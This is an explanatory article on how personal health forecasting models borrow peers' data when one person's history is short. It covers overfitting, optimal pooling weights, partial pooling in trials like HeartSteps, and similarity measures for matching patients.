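# Borrowing Other People's Data for Personal Health Models: Benefits, Bias and Privacy Risks

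## Why short personal histories make models unstable

A personal health model is a statistical model that uses one person's records to forecast something about that person, such as tomorrow's mood, next week's sleep, or the chance of surviving a stay in intensive care. Many people have only days or weeks of data for fitting a model, so researchers often add records from similar people, called peers, to those of the target person. Borrowing data can make forecasts more stable, but it can also produce a model that describes the peers instead of the target person. It also uses the peers' health records in a model made for somebody else.

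In a hypothetical case, a woman has worn a new smartwatch for 14 days. Each day the watch produces five numbers about her sleep and three about her heart rate, and she rates her mood on her phone in the morning and the evening. An app has to forecast tomorrow's mood from today's ten numbers. To fit a model, it needs pairs that match one day's numbers with the next day's mood, and 14 days contain 13 such pairs.

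### More inputs than the days can support

Even if none of the ten inputs is related to the next day's mood, an ordinary linear regression fitted to 13 pairs will appear to explain, on average, ten twelfths (83%) of the variation in her mood over those two weeks. The regression has 11 adjustable numbers (one coefficient for each input and a constant) and only 13 moods to match, so it can fit most of the chance variation. With 12 inputs, it would match all 13 moods exactly.

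Statisticians call this overfitting, and the errors appear when the model forecasts day 15. Suppose the days are independent and the inputs follow a normal distribution. A regression with *n* pairs and *k* inputs unrelated to mood then has an expected squared error on a new day that is (*n* − 2)/(*n* − *k* − 2) times the error from forecasting her average mood. For 13 pairs and ten inputs, the ratio is 11. It falls to about 1.4 with three inputs, and to about 1.1 with ten inputs and 90 days of records. The coefficients are also unstable, and one more day of data can make early bedtimes appear harmful when they had appeared beneficial.

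Real studies can have similar ratios of observations to inputs. Shah, Grennan and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized machine learning of depressed mood using wearables*, fitted a separate model to each of 14 people with moderate depression symptoms, using up to 43 inputs. They asked for four mood ratings a day over 30 days and received an average of 93 per person. They held back a quarter of the ratings at a time to check for overfitting, which left about 70 for fitting. Participants took cognitive tests and had their brain activity recorded only on days 1, 15 and 30, so each of those inputs rests on at most three measurements.

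Estimating how several symptoms influence one another takes even more data. Psychologists often use a vector autoregressive model, which predicts each variable from all the variables at the previous time point. With six variables, this model has 36 coefficients, compared with six for a plain autoregressive model, which predicts each variable only from its own previous value. Zhang (2026), in *From person-specific networks to personalized psychiatry*, calls this the "big network, short time series" problem.

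Series from a single person typically have 30 to 200 points, according to Dablander, Ryan and Haslbeck (2020), in *Choosing between AR(1) and VAR(1) models in typical psychological applications*. The plain model is wrong whenever sleep affects mood, because it sets every link between variables to zero. On a short series it can still come closer to the truth, because its six coefficients vary less from sample to sample than the fuller model's 36. This is the bias-variance trade-off, and the fuller model becomes the better choice only with more data. In the six-variable series that Dablander and colleagues simulated, the fuller model began to outperform the plain one at a median of 89 observations, though the figure depended heavily on how strong the links were. *Bioinformed idiographic symptom networks to identify neurobiological predictors of affective-state transitions* gives a similar guide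 of 75 to 100 observations for six variables, or about three months at one observation a day.

### Days that resemble each other

The 14 days also carry less information than 14 independent records would. They include only two Saturdays, and neighbouring days tend to be alike because one bad night often leads to another and a cold or a deadline affects most of a week. The usual measure of this resemblance is serial correlation (ρ), the correlation between one record and the next. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted, independent records that would carry the same information as the 14 days.

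For estimating an average, when the correlation fades by the same factor with each further day, the formulas that Tang and Landes (2020), in *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*, use reduce to

*m*′ = *m*²(1 − ρ)² / [*m*(1 − ρ²) − 2ρ(1 − ρ^*m*)]

where *m* is the number of records and *m*′ the effective number. Fourteen days with a serial correlation of 0.2 are worth between nine and ten independent days. At 0.5 they are worth about five, and at 0.8 about two. The woman in the example would need some 41 days at a correlation of 0.5 to have the information of 14 independent ones.

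Uncertainty grows faster than you would expect from these numbers, because the analyst also has to estimate the spread of the records from the same few effective observations. Tang and Landes calculate the expected 90% margin of error for comparing two treatments in one person with 12 pairs of measurements. It is 0.52 standard deviations if the pairs are independent, 0.92 at a correlation of 0.4, and 5.61 at a correlation of 0.8, which is too wide to rule out any plausible effect.

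Asking a user for ratings more often helps less than one might hope. Eight mood questions a day yield 112 ratings in two weeks, but ratings two hours apart will usually be more alike than ratings a day apart, so each one adds less information. For rare events, the number of events recorded can matter more than the length of the recording. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a proposal for tracking mental performance in real time, puts the requirement at tens of departures from the person's usual state, however many hours of recording that takes. Two weeks of data from a user who had one low-mood episode would supply only one of the tens of examples needed.

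### From personal-only to population models

A personal-only model trains only on the target person's own records, so every pattern it learns, including accidental ones, comes from those records. On the first day there are no records to train on, a problem known as the cold start. Wearables therefore need time to establish a baseline. Oura says its sensor ring usually needs two to four weeks of consistent wear, and Google recommends a month for the baseline behind its readiness score.

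The population model is at the other end. Developers train it once on many people's records and apply it unchanged to everyone. It can make a forecast on the first day, and its coefficients are stable because they are estimated from thousands of records. But it reproduces the common pattern even for people who don't fit it. If late exercise improves sleep for most people but worsens hers, the model will overestimate how well she sleeps after every late run, and more data from other people will not correct the error.

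Augmentation, one of several methods in between, adds peers' records to the target person's training data. For example, *Personalized Counterfactual Framework* (Subramanian and Rahmani, 2025) adds the records of the three most similar participants and gives the target person's own records a higher fixed weight. Other versions give each peer's records a similarity weight, based on how closely the peer resembles the target person.

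Partial pooling fits one model to everyone's data and pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, more strongly when that person has few records. Suppose the group sleeps seven hours on average and a new user has averaged five and a half over three nights. Partial pooling might estimate her usual sleep at six and a half hours. After two months of the same short nights, the estimate would be close to five and a half.

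Developers can also train a model on group data and then continue training it on one person's records, a step called fine-tuning. In *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting*, Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning with too few samples may fit the model to noise, so a short personal history can still make it unstable.

Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, group many of these compromises under the name "hybrid" and credit them with overcoming the cold start. That slightly overstates the benefit, because one of their own hybrids relies on a personal baseline for each participant, which they say would take a few days of observation to estimate for a new user. Until then, the new user in effect gets the group's forecast.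 All the in-between methods accept some error from other people's patterns in return for less erratic estimates, and this trade-off becomes less worthwhile as the user's own history grows.

### The records, and two different kinds of shortage

Wearable studies almost always use summaries of the raw sensor signal, such as hours slept, average heart rate, step counts, or a manufacturer's score from 0 to 100. Subramanian and Rahmani had 14 such physiological features from rings and watches that 20 college students wore for an average of 7.8 months.

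Phone sensing adds location, movement and screen time. Hammelrath and colleagues used location traces to calculate distance travelled and minutes at home during the two hours before each mood rating. The phones logged a position only when it changed, so when a trace was empty, the researchers generally assumed that the person had stayed at home for the full two hours. Some of the values are therefore guesses.

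The mood ratings usually come from ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone presents short questionnaires several times a day so that people report how they feel now rather than how they remember feeling last week. In the study by Hammelrath and colleagues, outpatients with depression, anxiety and related disorders rated eight negative emotions on a seven-point scale, eight times a day for 14 days. Zhang estimates that people answer about 80% of prompts on average. Of the 403 patients who supplied data to the Hammelrath study, 242 remained after quality checks. Of those excluded, 123 had answered too few prompts, so studies of short histories tend to leave out the people with the least data.

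A model for an intensive care patient cannot be trained on that patient's own data, because the patient has one stay and one outcome, which is still unknown when doctors need the prediction. A wearable user supplies a new outcome every day, so yesterday's outcome can train today's model. The intensive care patient's measurements can be used to select peers and as inputs to the finished model, but even a "personal" model has to be trained on other people's records.

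Kim and Dubin (2026) work in this setting in *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity*. For each patient, they rank the others by similarity, keep the most similar 10% to 100%, and fit a new regression to only those patients. At 100%, every patient gets the same regression, which is the population model. *Dynamic Prediction of Joint Longitudinal-Survival Models Using a Similarity-Based Approach* (2025) uses a similar method. It matches patients on baseline characteristics and early intensive-care measurements, including vital signs from the second day, and predicts survival about three and a half days after the first 24 hours.

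A hospital database of 100,000 stays may still hold very few patients comparable to an 85-year-old with a rare combination of diseases. *Effective sample size* (2023) adapts the idea of effective numbers to measure how many similar patients a prediction effectively relies on.

### Measuring a forecast

When the outcome is a number, such as heart rate or a mood score, the simplest measure of error is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses in the outcome's own units. The root mean squared error squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. If four heart-rate forecasts miss by 2, 2, 2 and 10 beats per minute, the mean absolute error is 4 and the root mean squared error is about 5.3.

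Neither figure means much unless we know how much the person's mood varies. An error of half a point on a seven-point mood scale is impressive if someone's mood swings by three points a day, but worthless if it hardly moves. The natural comparison is the person-mean baseline, which always predicts the person's own past average. A model can score far better than the population model just by reflecting that some people are usually gloomier than others. To be useful for deciding when to offer help, it has to beat the person-mean baseline as well.

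Other outcomes are yes or no, such as a low-mood day or a death. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of actual events that it flags. If ten days in a hundred are low-mood days, a model that predicts "fine" every day has 90% accuracy and zero recall. Both measures depend on how high the predicted probability must be before the model flags an event. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this threshold should be set by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm, which is a medical judgement.

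Three further measures use the probabilities directly. Discrimination is the extent to which cases with the event receive higher probabilities than cases without it. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the forecasts would then be far too low.

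Checking calibration reveals that fault. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the event. A model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the reverse. The Brier score, which reflects both, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The Brier score also has to be compared with a baseline, because when 10% of cases have the event, a constant forecast of 10% already scores 0.09.

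Borrowing other people's data raises three questions. The first is whether adding peers' records reduces the average forecast error for the target person, compared with both a model fitted only to her data and a forecast that uses her own past average. The second is which people the resulting model describes wrongly, even where the average error falls. The third is what an outsider can learn about the peers from a model fitted partly to their records.

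## How much weight borrowed data should get

The trade-off in borrowing is easiest to see with a single average. Suppose the woman with the new smartwatch wants to know her usual resting heart rate. The average of her own few readings has no systematic error, but it could easily be several beats out. The average of people like her is steadier, though their usual heart rate is probably not quite the same as hers. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, calculated the best mixture of the two. The estimate is

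(1 − α) × own mean + α × peers' mean

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the peers.

### The best weight

The calculation compares two expected squared errors. The error of her own mean, *e*₀, is the day-to-day variance of her heart rate divided by the number of days. The error of the peers' mean as an estimate of her usual heart rate, *e*₁, is the squared difference between her true average and theirs, plus the variance of the peers' mean. Adding peers reduces that variance but doesn't change the difference.

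If the chance errors in the two means are independent, the mixture has an expected squared error of

(1 − α)²*e*₀ + α²*e*₁

A larger α shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

α* = *e*₀ / (*e*₀ + *e*₁)

At the best weight, α*, the error is (1 − α*)*e*₀, so a best weight of 0.3 lowers the error by 30%. Half the best weight still gives three quarters of the possible reduction. Twice the best weight gives none, and anything higher makes the estimate worse than her own mean. An analyst who is unsure of the best weight should therefore choose a low one.

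In a constructed example, her resting heart rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 beats per minute (bpm), her peers' true average is 3 bpm away from hers, and the peers' mean has a variance of 0.5. After four days, *e*₀ is 36/4 = 9 and *e*₁ is 3² + 0.5 = 9.5. The best weight for the peers' data is about 0.49. It reduces the squared error from 9 to about 4.6, so the typical error falls from 3 bpm to just over 2.

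After 36 days, *e*₀ is only 1, and the best weight is about 0.10. An app that kept the weight at 0.5 would have an error of 2.6, compared with 1 if it ignored the peers.

| Own days | Error of own mean | Best weight on peers | Error at best weight | Error at a fixed weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 0.49 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

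In this example, the fixed weight starts to do harm on day 12. The weight on the peers has to fall as the person's history grows, because her own mean becomes more accurate while the 3 bpm difference remains.

We can also express the value of the peers' data in days of her own readings. A peer mean with an error of 9.5 is as accurate as the mean of 3.8 days of her readings (36/9.5). Its best weight is 3.8 divided by the sum of 3.8 and the number of days she has recorded, which is 3.8/7.8 after four days and 3.8/39.8 after 36. Even a million such peers would be worth only four days. According to Grimberg and colleagues, if the peers' true average is one standard deviation away from hers, knowing it perfectly is worth one day of her own data.

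The calculation assumes that her daily readings are independent. If they have a serial correlation of 0.5, her four-day mean has an error of about 18.6 instead of 9, and the best weight for her peers' data rises to 0.66. After 36 days, the best weight is still 0.23. An app that ignored the correlation would borrow too little. The formula also assumes that her chance errors are unrelated to her peers'. If everyone's readings were taken during the same heatwave, both means are too high, and mixing them removes less of the error.

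### Estimating the difference from the peers

Nobody knows how far her true average is from her peers'. Grimberg and colleagues acknowledge that their best weight depends on quantities an analyst is unlikely to know, and they leave open whether any practical method would work as well.

The obvious substitute is the gap between her observed mean and the peers' mean. The expected square of this gap equals *e*₀ + *e*₁, so an app could estimate the weight by dividing *e*₀ by the squared gap, with a maximum of 1. However, this estimate is least reliable when she has little data, which is when borrowing could help most. After four days, the observed gap has a standard error of about 3 bpm, as large as the true difference. If her four-day mean happens to match her peers', the estimated weight is 1 and the app discards her own data. If chance widens the gap to 6 bpm, the estimated weight is 0.25.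 Both gaps are within about one standard error of the true difference, for which the correct weight is 0.49.

One way around this is to average the squared gap across many people. A single person's gap is mostly noise, but the average is much steadier.

### Partial pooling and its history

Partial pooling applies the same arithmetic with the typical difference between people in place of this woman's own difference. If people's true averages vary around the group mean with variance τ², then the group mean, used as an estimate for a randomly chosen member, has an expected squared error of τ² (ignoring the small error in the group mean itself). Putting τ² in place of *e*₁ gives the weight on the group mean:

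(σ²/*n*) / (σ²/*n* + τ²)

Here σ² is the day-to-day variance within a person and *n* is the number of days. The earlier sleep example fits this formula if the standard deviation is 1.5 hours between one person's nights and about 0.6 hours between different people's usual sleep. The weight on the group is then two thirds after three nights and 0.09 after 60.

An analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance due to daily noise from the variance of people's observed averages. Suppose 40 people each have four days of heart-rate data, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 6 bpm and a standard deviation between people of 3 bpm. The correct weight is 0.5, and an estimate of τ² within one standard error of the truth gives a weight between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, compared with 0.25 to 1 when using the woman's own gap. The drawback is that everyone with the same amount of data gets the same weight,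 including a person 9 bpm from the group, whose mean squared error would rise from 9 using their own data alone to 22.5.

The idea goes back to 1961, when the statisticians James and Stein studied the problem of estimating several averages from one noisy measurement of each. If there are *p* measurements, all with variance *v*, their estimator pulls each one towards a fixed point by the fraction

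(*p* − 2)*v* / *S*

where *S* is the sum of the squared distances from that point. This is nearly the same weight again, the noise variance divided by an average squared gap. With three or more averages, the total expected squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. As Grimberg and colleagues point out, the proof needs normally distributed, uncorrelated measurements with equal variances. It also concerns the total, so the estimate for a particular person can still get worse.

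Empirical Bayes means estimating the spread between people from the data and then treating that estimate as prior knowledge. *reBandit* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024), whose algorithm for a cannabis study is described below, cites two sources for its version. Morris set out empirical Bayes methods in 1983, and Laird and Ware described random-effects models for repeated measurements in 1982. In those models, each person's coefficients are the group's coefficients plus a personal deviation, so the approach works for regression coefficients, such as the effect of late exercise on sleep, as well as for averages.

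### When own and borrowed data conflict

Ordinary partial pooling gives the group's data the same weight however far a person's own readings are from it. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes which values are plausible before the new data arrive. Statisticians who borrow data from earlier trials have developed priors that can give the borrowed data less weight when it conflicts with the new data.

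A power prior raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power between 0 and 1. For an average, this counts each borrowed record as a fraction of a record. In the heart-rate example, a peer mean with a variance of 0.5 could come from 72 independent readings as variable as the woman's own. Those readings carry as much information about her as 3.8 days of her own data, so the best power is 3.8/72, or about 0.05. With the power fixed, the peers' share falls automatically as her history grows, but it doesn't change when their data conflict with hers. Analysts can instead estimate the power from how well the two sets of data agree, although with four days of readings the noisy gap is a problem again.

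A robust mixture prior gives some probability to the person resembling the peers and the rest to a broad alternative in which her true value could be almost anything. Her own data then shift the probability towards whichever possibility predicted them better.

Suppose the peers average 60 bpm. The analyst assumes an 80% chance that she is like them, with a standard deviation of 3 bpm, and a 20% chance of a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 15 bpm. If her four-day mean is 63 bpm, the combined estimate is 61.6 bpm, which gives the peers a weight of 0.46. If her mean is 75 bpm, the chance that she is like the peers drops to about 4%, the estimate is 74.1 bpm, and the peers' weight falls to 0.06. Partial pooling with the same peers would have given 67.5 bpm for that second mean.

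The protection is weaker for moderate conflicts. With a four-day mean of 69, the peers still get a weight of 0.34, because a 9 bpm gap could be partly due to chance. These figures also depend on the analyst's choice of 80% and of the wider spread, and a short history does little to correct a poor choice.

Asadi, Bellet and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Algorithms for Online Personalized Mean Estimation*, use a stricter rule. Each participant starts by treating everyone else as a possible peer, then drops anyone whose average has a confidence interval that no longer overlaps with their own. The method weights the remaining peers in proportion to their number of records. Another version also takes into account how much the intervals overlap.

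With ordinary 95% intervals and the heart-rate figures above, two people with four days of data each would have to differ by almost 12 bpm before either stopped using the other's data. With 36 days each, the threshold would be about 4 bpm, so the method is least selective at the start. The actual algorithm's intervals are even wider, because they have to hold for all participants at every time step. The main analysis also assumes that some participants have exactly the same mean, which suits identical temperature sensors better than people, although an extension covers groups with similar means.

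Discarding peers altogether can waste useful data. In *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider a children's hospital that wants to predict which patients will develop long COVID. Its cohort is small because each child needs a confirmed infection and at least two years of medical history. Other hospitals have relevant records, but their patients differ, and existing methods would discard all of a hospital's records if it looked too different overall.

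Liu and colleagues instead estimate each child's probability of belonging to several groups with different baseline health, then borrow between hospitals within each group. A hospital with an unusual mix of patients can still contribute information about the children who resemble the target hospital's. In simulations, this method predicted better than using only the target hospital's data or matching whole hospitals. The analyst has to specify the number of groups in advance, and the method relies on children in the same group having similar risk factors wherever they are treated.

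### IntelligentPooling in the HeartSteps study

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Up to five times a day, it decides whether to suggest a short walk and measures the result as the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes. Too many messages may lead people to ignore the app, so it needs to learn when a suggestion helps each user.

*IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that uses partial pooling to learn how much weight to give other users' data. In its linear model, each user's coefficients are *w*ᵢ = *w*_pop + *u*ᵢ, where *w*_pop is common to everyone and *u*ᵢ is the user's deviation from it. The algorithm sets the variance of these deviations by empirical Bayes. If the variance is zero, all users share the same coefficients, and as it grows, each user's estimates depend more on their own data. The algorithm then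 uses Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a message, sending with a probability equal to the estimated chance that sending is better than not sending. When the better choice is uncertain, it therefore tries both over time, and the results improve the next estimate.

The researchers first tested IntelligentPooling on simulated users based on an earlier six-week HeartSteps trial with 41 sedentary adults. Each simulated trial had 32 users and lasted ten weeks. They measured regret, the reward lost by not making the best choice each time. Full pooling, which uses one model for everybody, did very well when all users responded alike but worse as they differed more. Personal-only models could adapt to individuals but learned slowly. IntelligentPooling had 26% lower regret than a competing method that borrows data through a network of similar users.

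One simulation had two hidden groups of users. A walking suggestion was usually the better message for the first group and usually the worse one for the second. Full pooling barely distinguished the groups, sending walking suggestions 49% of the time to the first and 46% to the second. Personal-only models sent them 65% and 49% of the time, and IntelligentPooling sent them 59% and 36% of the time. The network method separated the groups almost as well as IntelligentPooling, at 57% and 35%, but it used partly accurate information about which users were alike, which IntelligentPooling did not have.

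The live test involved ten people with stage 1 hypertension in a 90-day trial in Seattle. They joined after another ten participants, whose data the algorithm could also use. Each person had at most 450 decision points, of which only about 23%, or roughly 100, were usable. The app did not send suggestions when, for example, the person was already active or their watch had lost its connection. With so little data, the researchers let only two coefficients vary between people, one for the usual step count and one for the overall effect of a suggestion.

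The algorithm sent an average of 0.2 suggestions per person per day, about 180 in total. The average log step count was 4.47 in the half-hours after a suggestion and 3.65 when the app sent nothing. If these are natural logarithms, the typical step count was more than twice as high after a suggestion. This difference is not a fair estimate of the effect, because the algorithm sent suggestions more often when it predicted they would work.

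The pilot gives better evidence about how the estimates behaved. When Tomkins and colleagues fitted all three kinds of model to the collected data, the personal-only estimates hardly moved from their starting values, while the partially pooled ones moved faster and still differed between users. Full pooling might have led to too many messages for one user who showed little sign of benefit. The pilot had no comparison group using another algorithm, and the researchers call its results preliminary.

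Of the 45 HeartSteps participants whose data appear in *Counterfactual inference in sequential experiments* (2022), 35 had algorithms that learned only from their own responses. The ten pooled users were a feasibility group defined by when they enrolled, so comparing them with the other 35 would not isolate the effect of pooling.

### Choices in later trials

Later teams facing the same choice have reached different answers. Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, used full pooling. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's trial, which enrolled 79 participants, each with 140 decision times over 70 days. The team expected people to respond differently from one another but judged the brushing data too noisy for separate models.

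Afterwards they built a simulation from the 72 participants with usable data and reran the trial with each approach. The average brushing score was 69.7 with full pooling and 69.4 with personal-only models. The score is roughly in seconds of good brushing, so the gain was about a third of a second. At the 25th percentile of participants, the two approaches were practically equal. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but judging by their figures, it seems to have made little difference. The comparison did not include partial pooling.

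Ghosh and colleagues chose partial pooling for MiWaves, a study aimed at reducing cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. They planned for 120 participants, with 60 decision points each over 30 days. They considered personal-only models unworkable with so little data, and compared their algorithm with full pooling and with sending messages at random.

In simulations where messages had little effect and users did not tire of them, partial pooling earned an average total reward of 128.5 per person. Full pooling earned 127.8, no better than random sending. When the researchers gave messages a strong effect, partial and full pooling both earned 132.2. They attribute this tie to how they added the effect, which made the simulated users more alike. That fits the formula, which puts almost all the weight on the group when τ² is small.

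Partial pooling also has to run reliably without supervision, since researchers can't rewrite the algorithm halfway through a trial. Tomkins and colleagues reported that IntelligentPooling was stable throughout their pilot. Ghosh and colleagues say it fails to run stably and autonomously online, but also say they could not get the published code to work. They designed a different procedure for updating the variances, so the disagreement seems to be more about the software than about partial pooling itself.

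LowSalt4Life 2 uses a model with both group-level and individual coefficients to help people with hypertension eat less salt. The app decides whether to send a notification when a participant arrives at a grocery shop or restaurant. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, expected only two to four such visits a week, so they planned to update each person's model twice, after two and four months. By the first update, a participant would have about 17 to 35 decision points. Monthly updates would have required too much computing. The model can also borrow less for people who join early, because few others have provided data by then.

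The ADAPT trial of physical activity borrows from an earlier study rather than from other current participants. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) plan to run a separate algorithm for each of 75 people over 36 weeks. The earlier study's results provide the starting values, and each person's own data gradually outweigh them. The main outcome is a weekly questionnaire about how participants feel about being active, so even someone who answers every questionnaire supplies only 36 outcomes.

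The ADAPT model takes its coefficients for estimating whether a person still finds the app useful from the earlier trial and never updates them, because the researchers think the signal is too weak to learn for each participant. The weight on borrowed data therefore stays at 1 for those coefficients. This can be reasonable if a personal estimate would be very noisy even after 36 weeks, but the algorithm will not adjust to a participant whose signs of fatigue are unusual.

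None of these trials randomly assigned participants to different degrees of pooling. The evidence that one degree works better than another comes from simulations, and their results depend heavily on how much the simulated people differ.

### Learning from many different peers

With many peers, giving them all the same weight is wasteful, since some will be much more similar to the target person than others. *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (Chayti, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2021) extends the earlier result from two averages to models with many coefficients and many peers. As in that result, if the peers differ from the target person, the best total weight on them falls towards zero as her data accumulate, and so does the benefit of borrowing. The best division of that weight among the peers also changes, and eventually only those least different from her should get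 any.

They also propose estimating the difference between the peers and the target person and subtracting it, so that the peers' data no longer biases the model towards them. This considerably changes how much weight a peer should get, because a peer whose heart rate is always 3 bpm higher is very informative once we know the difference. But the estimate still has to come from the target person's own noisy data.

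Zhang and Azizan (2025), in *Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction*, developed a correction that needs no advance knowledge of how different the participants are. Their bound on each participant's expected squared error is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for learning alone multiplied by

max(1/*n*, δ)

where *n* is now the number of participants and δ measures how different they are, from 0 for identical to 1 for extremely different. With 100 nearly identical people, the multiplier is 0.01. With 100 people and a δ of 0.3 it is 0.3, and recruiting another thousand would not improve it. At a δ of 1 the multiplier is 1, the same as learning alone. Unlike the benefit of a simple weighted average, this proportional reduction does not disappear as the histories grow.

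Roughly, the app in the heart-rate example would take the woman's reading on a hot day, subtract the average participant's reading on such a day, and add back the average across all participants and days. If heat raises everyone's heart rate by a similar amount, the subtraction removes that effect and leaves her personal difference from the group, which varies less from day to day. The average added back has little error because the group is large. If her heart responds unusually to heat, the subtraction removes less noise and the correction helps her less.

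The method can only remove variation that the app can link to recorded circumstances and that other people share, so a bad night caused by a private worry would remain as noise. The theory also assumes that observations are independent and that participants exchange information at every step. In its simplest form, the two most dissimilar participants determine δ for the whole group. Because the bound leaves out constant factors, it does not guarantee that a woman with four days of readings would do at least as well as she would with only her own data.

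## How similar people are found

Analysts don't know how much a peer differs from the target person, so they estimate it by comparing recorded features such as age, resting heart rate and usual bedtime. They assume that people who match on those features also match on whatever the model has to learn.

### Choosing and scaling the features

The analyst chooses features, puts them on a common scale, computes a similarity score between the target person and everyone else, and keeps the people with the highest scores. Recent intensive-care studies build on a version of this procedure that Lee, Maslove and Dubin published in *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data* (2015). Lee and colleagues described each of 17,152 admissions to a Boston hospital's intensive care units using data from the first 24 hours, including the lowest and highest vital signs in every six-hour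 period, blood tests, urine output, age and type of admission. For each patient, they trained a model on the closest matches to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital.

The right features depend on the question. The review *Uncovering the Understanding of the Concept of Patient Similarity in Cancer Research* found that the meaning of similarity varied with a study's aim, methods, cancer type and available data. Clinicians can judge which features matter. For *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, three clinicians agreed on importance weights from 1 to 10. They gave 10 to the number of years a patient had had diabetes, hypertension or high blood lipids, 5 to age and 2 to body mass index.

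Without scaling, the feature with the largest numbers dominates the comparison. Suppose the woman with the new smartwatch walks 8,000 steps a day and sleeps seven hours. One candidate walks 8,300 steps and sleeps four hours, and another walks 9,000 steps and sleeps seven. On the raw numbers, the first is much closer to her, because a three-hour difference in sleep counts only as much as a three-step difference in walking.

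Lee and colleagues rescaled every continuous feature to run from −1 to 1. For categories such as gender, they counted a match as 1 and a mismatch as −1. Rescaling by the lowest and highest values is sensitive to errors, because one false reading of 60,000 steps would squeeze everyone else's values into a narrow band. In *Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning for Similar Patients Retrieval From Electronic Health Records*, Li, Shukla and colleagues (2025) replaced extreme values before rescaling.

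### What each measure leaves out

Cosine similarity, the score that Lee and colleagues used, treats each person's features as the coordinates of an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. For people *A* and *B*, with features numbered by *p*, it is

cos(*A*, *B*) = Σ*a*ₚ*b*ₚ / (√Σ*a*ₚ² × √Σ*b*ₚ²)

The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

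Kim and Dubin show how this can mislead with the example *A* = (1, 2, 0), *B* = (0, 1, 0) and *C* = (1, 2, 2). *A* and *C* agree on two of the three features, while *A* and *B* agree on only one. Yet *A* has a cosine similarity of 0.894 with *B* and 0.745 with *C*. Straight-line distance also ranks *B* closer to *A*, at 1.41 versus 2 for *C*. In both measures, the one large mismatch between *A* and *C* outweighs their two exact matches.

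Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the arrows, so (1, 2, 0) and (10, 20, 0) score a perfect 1. The score also depends on where zero is. Suppose one person has a resting heart rate of 60 bpm and sleeps seven hours, while another has a heart rate of 80 bpm and sleeps five. Their raw numbers score 0.999, but if the analyst first subtracts group averages of 70 bpm and six hours, the score is −1.

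Straight-line (Euclidean) distance does respond to size, but it counts overlapping features several times. If a watch reports hours asleep, time in bed and a sleep score, a difference in sleep enters the distance three times. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this using the features' spread and the correlations between them, but those correlations are hard to estimate with many features and few people. In its standard form, it also doesn't account for whether a feature is related to the outcome.

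Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together. One person's daily steps, varying between 3,000 and 5,000, can correlate perfectly with another's, varying between 12,000 and 14,000, because correlation ignores both the level and the size of the swings. It also requires the series to move at the same time. Dynamic time warping relaxes that requirement by stretching or compressing one series to match the other as closely as possible, so two patients whose fevers peaked in the third and seventh hours may look almost identical. This helps when a disease progresses at different speeds, but it discards timing information that may be needed to model sleep.

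*Patient Similarity Computation for Clinical Decision Support* (2025) combines time warping with fixed characteristics to predict coronary artery disease and heart failure. Based on tests of series of different lengths, it recommends 12 hours of data as a practical window for emergency and intensive care. *Sequential Data–Based Patient Similarity Framework for Patient Outcome Prediction* compares lists of events using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one patient's sequence into another's.

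A neural network can also convert each record into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and the analyst then compares the embeddings. One such network, an autoencoder, learns to compress a record and reconstruct it. It may discard a rare but important laboratory value that hardly affects the reconstruction.

Li and colleagues tested embeddings on records from two hospitals, using the most similar patients to predict kidney injury and death within a year. They also tried versions of Mahalanobis distance that use past outcomes to learn which differences matter. In the Kansas hospital's data, which had 579 features, Euclidean distance on the raw records had an F1 score of 0.284 (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real events). Learned Mahalanobis distances scored 0.314 to 0.381, and autoencoder embeddings with Euclidean distance scored 0.330 to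 0.364. The best combination of an autoencoder and a learned distance scored 0.412. In the Wisconsin hospital's data, however, embeddings rarely improved on a learned distance applied to the raw records.

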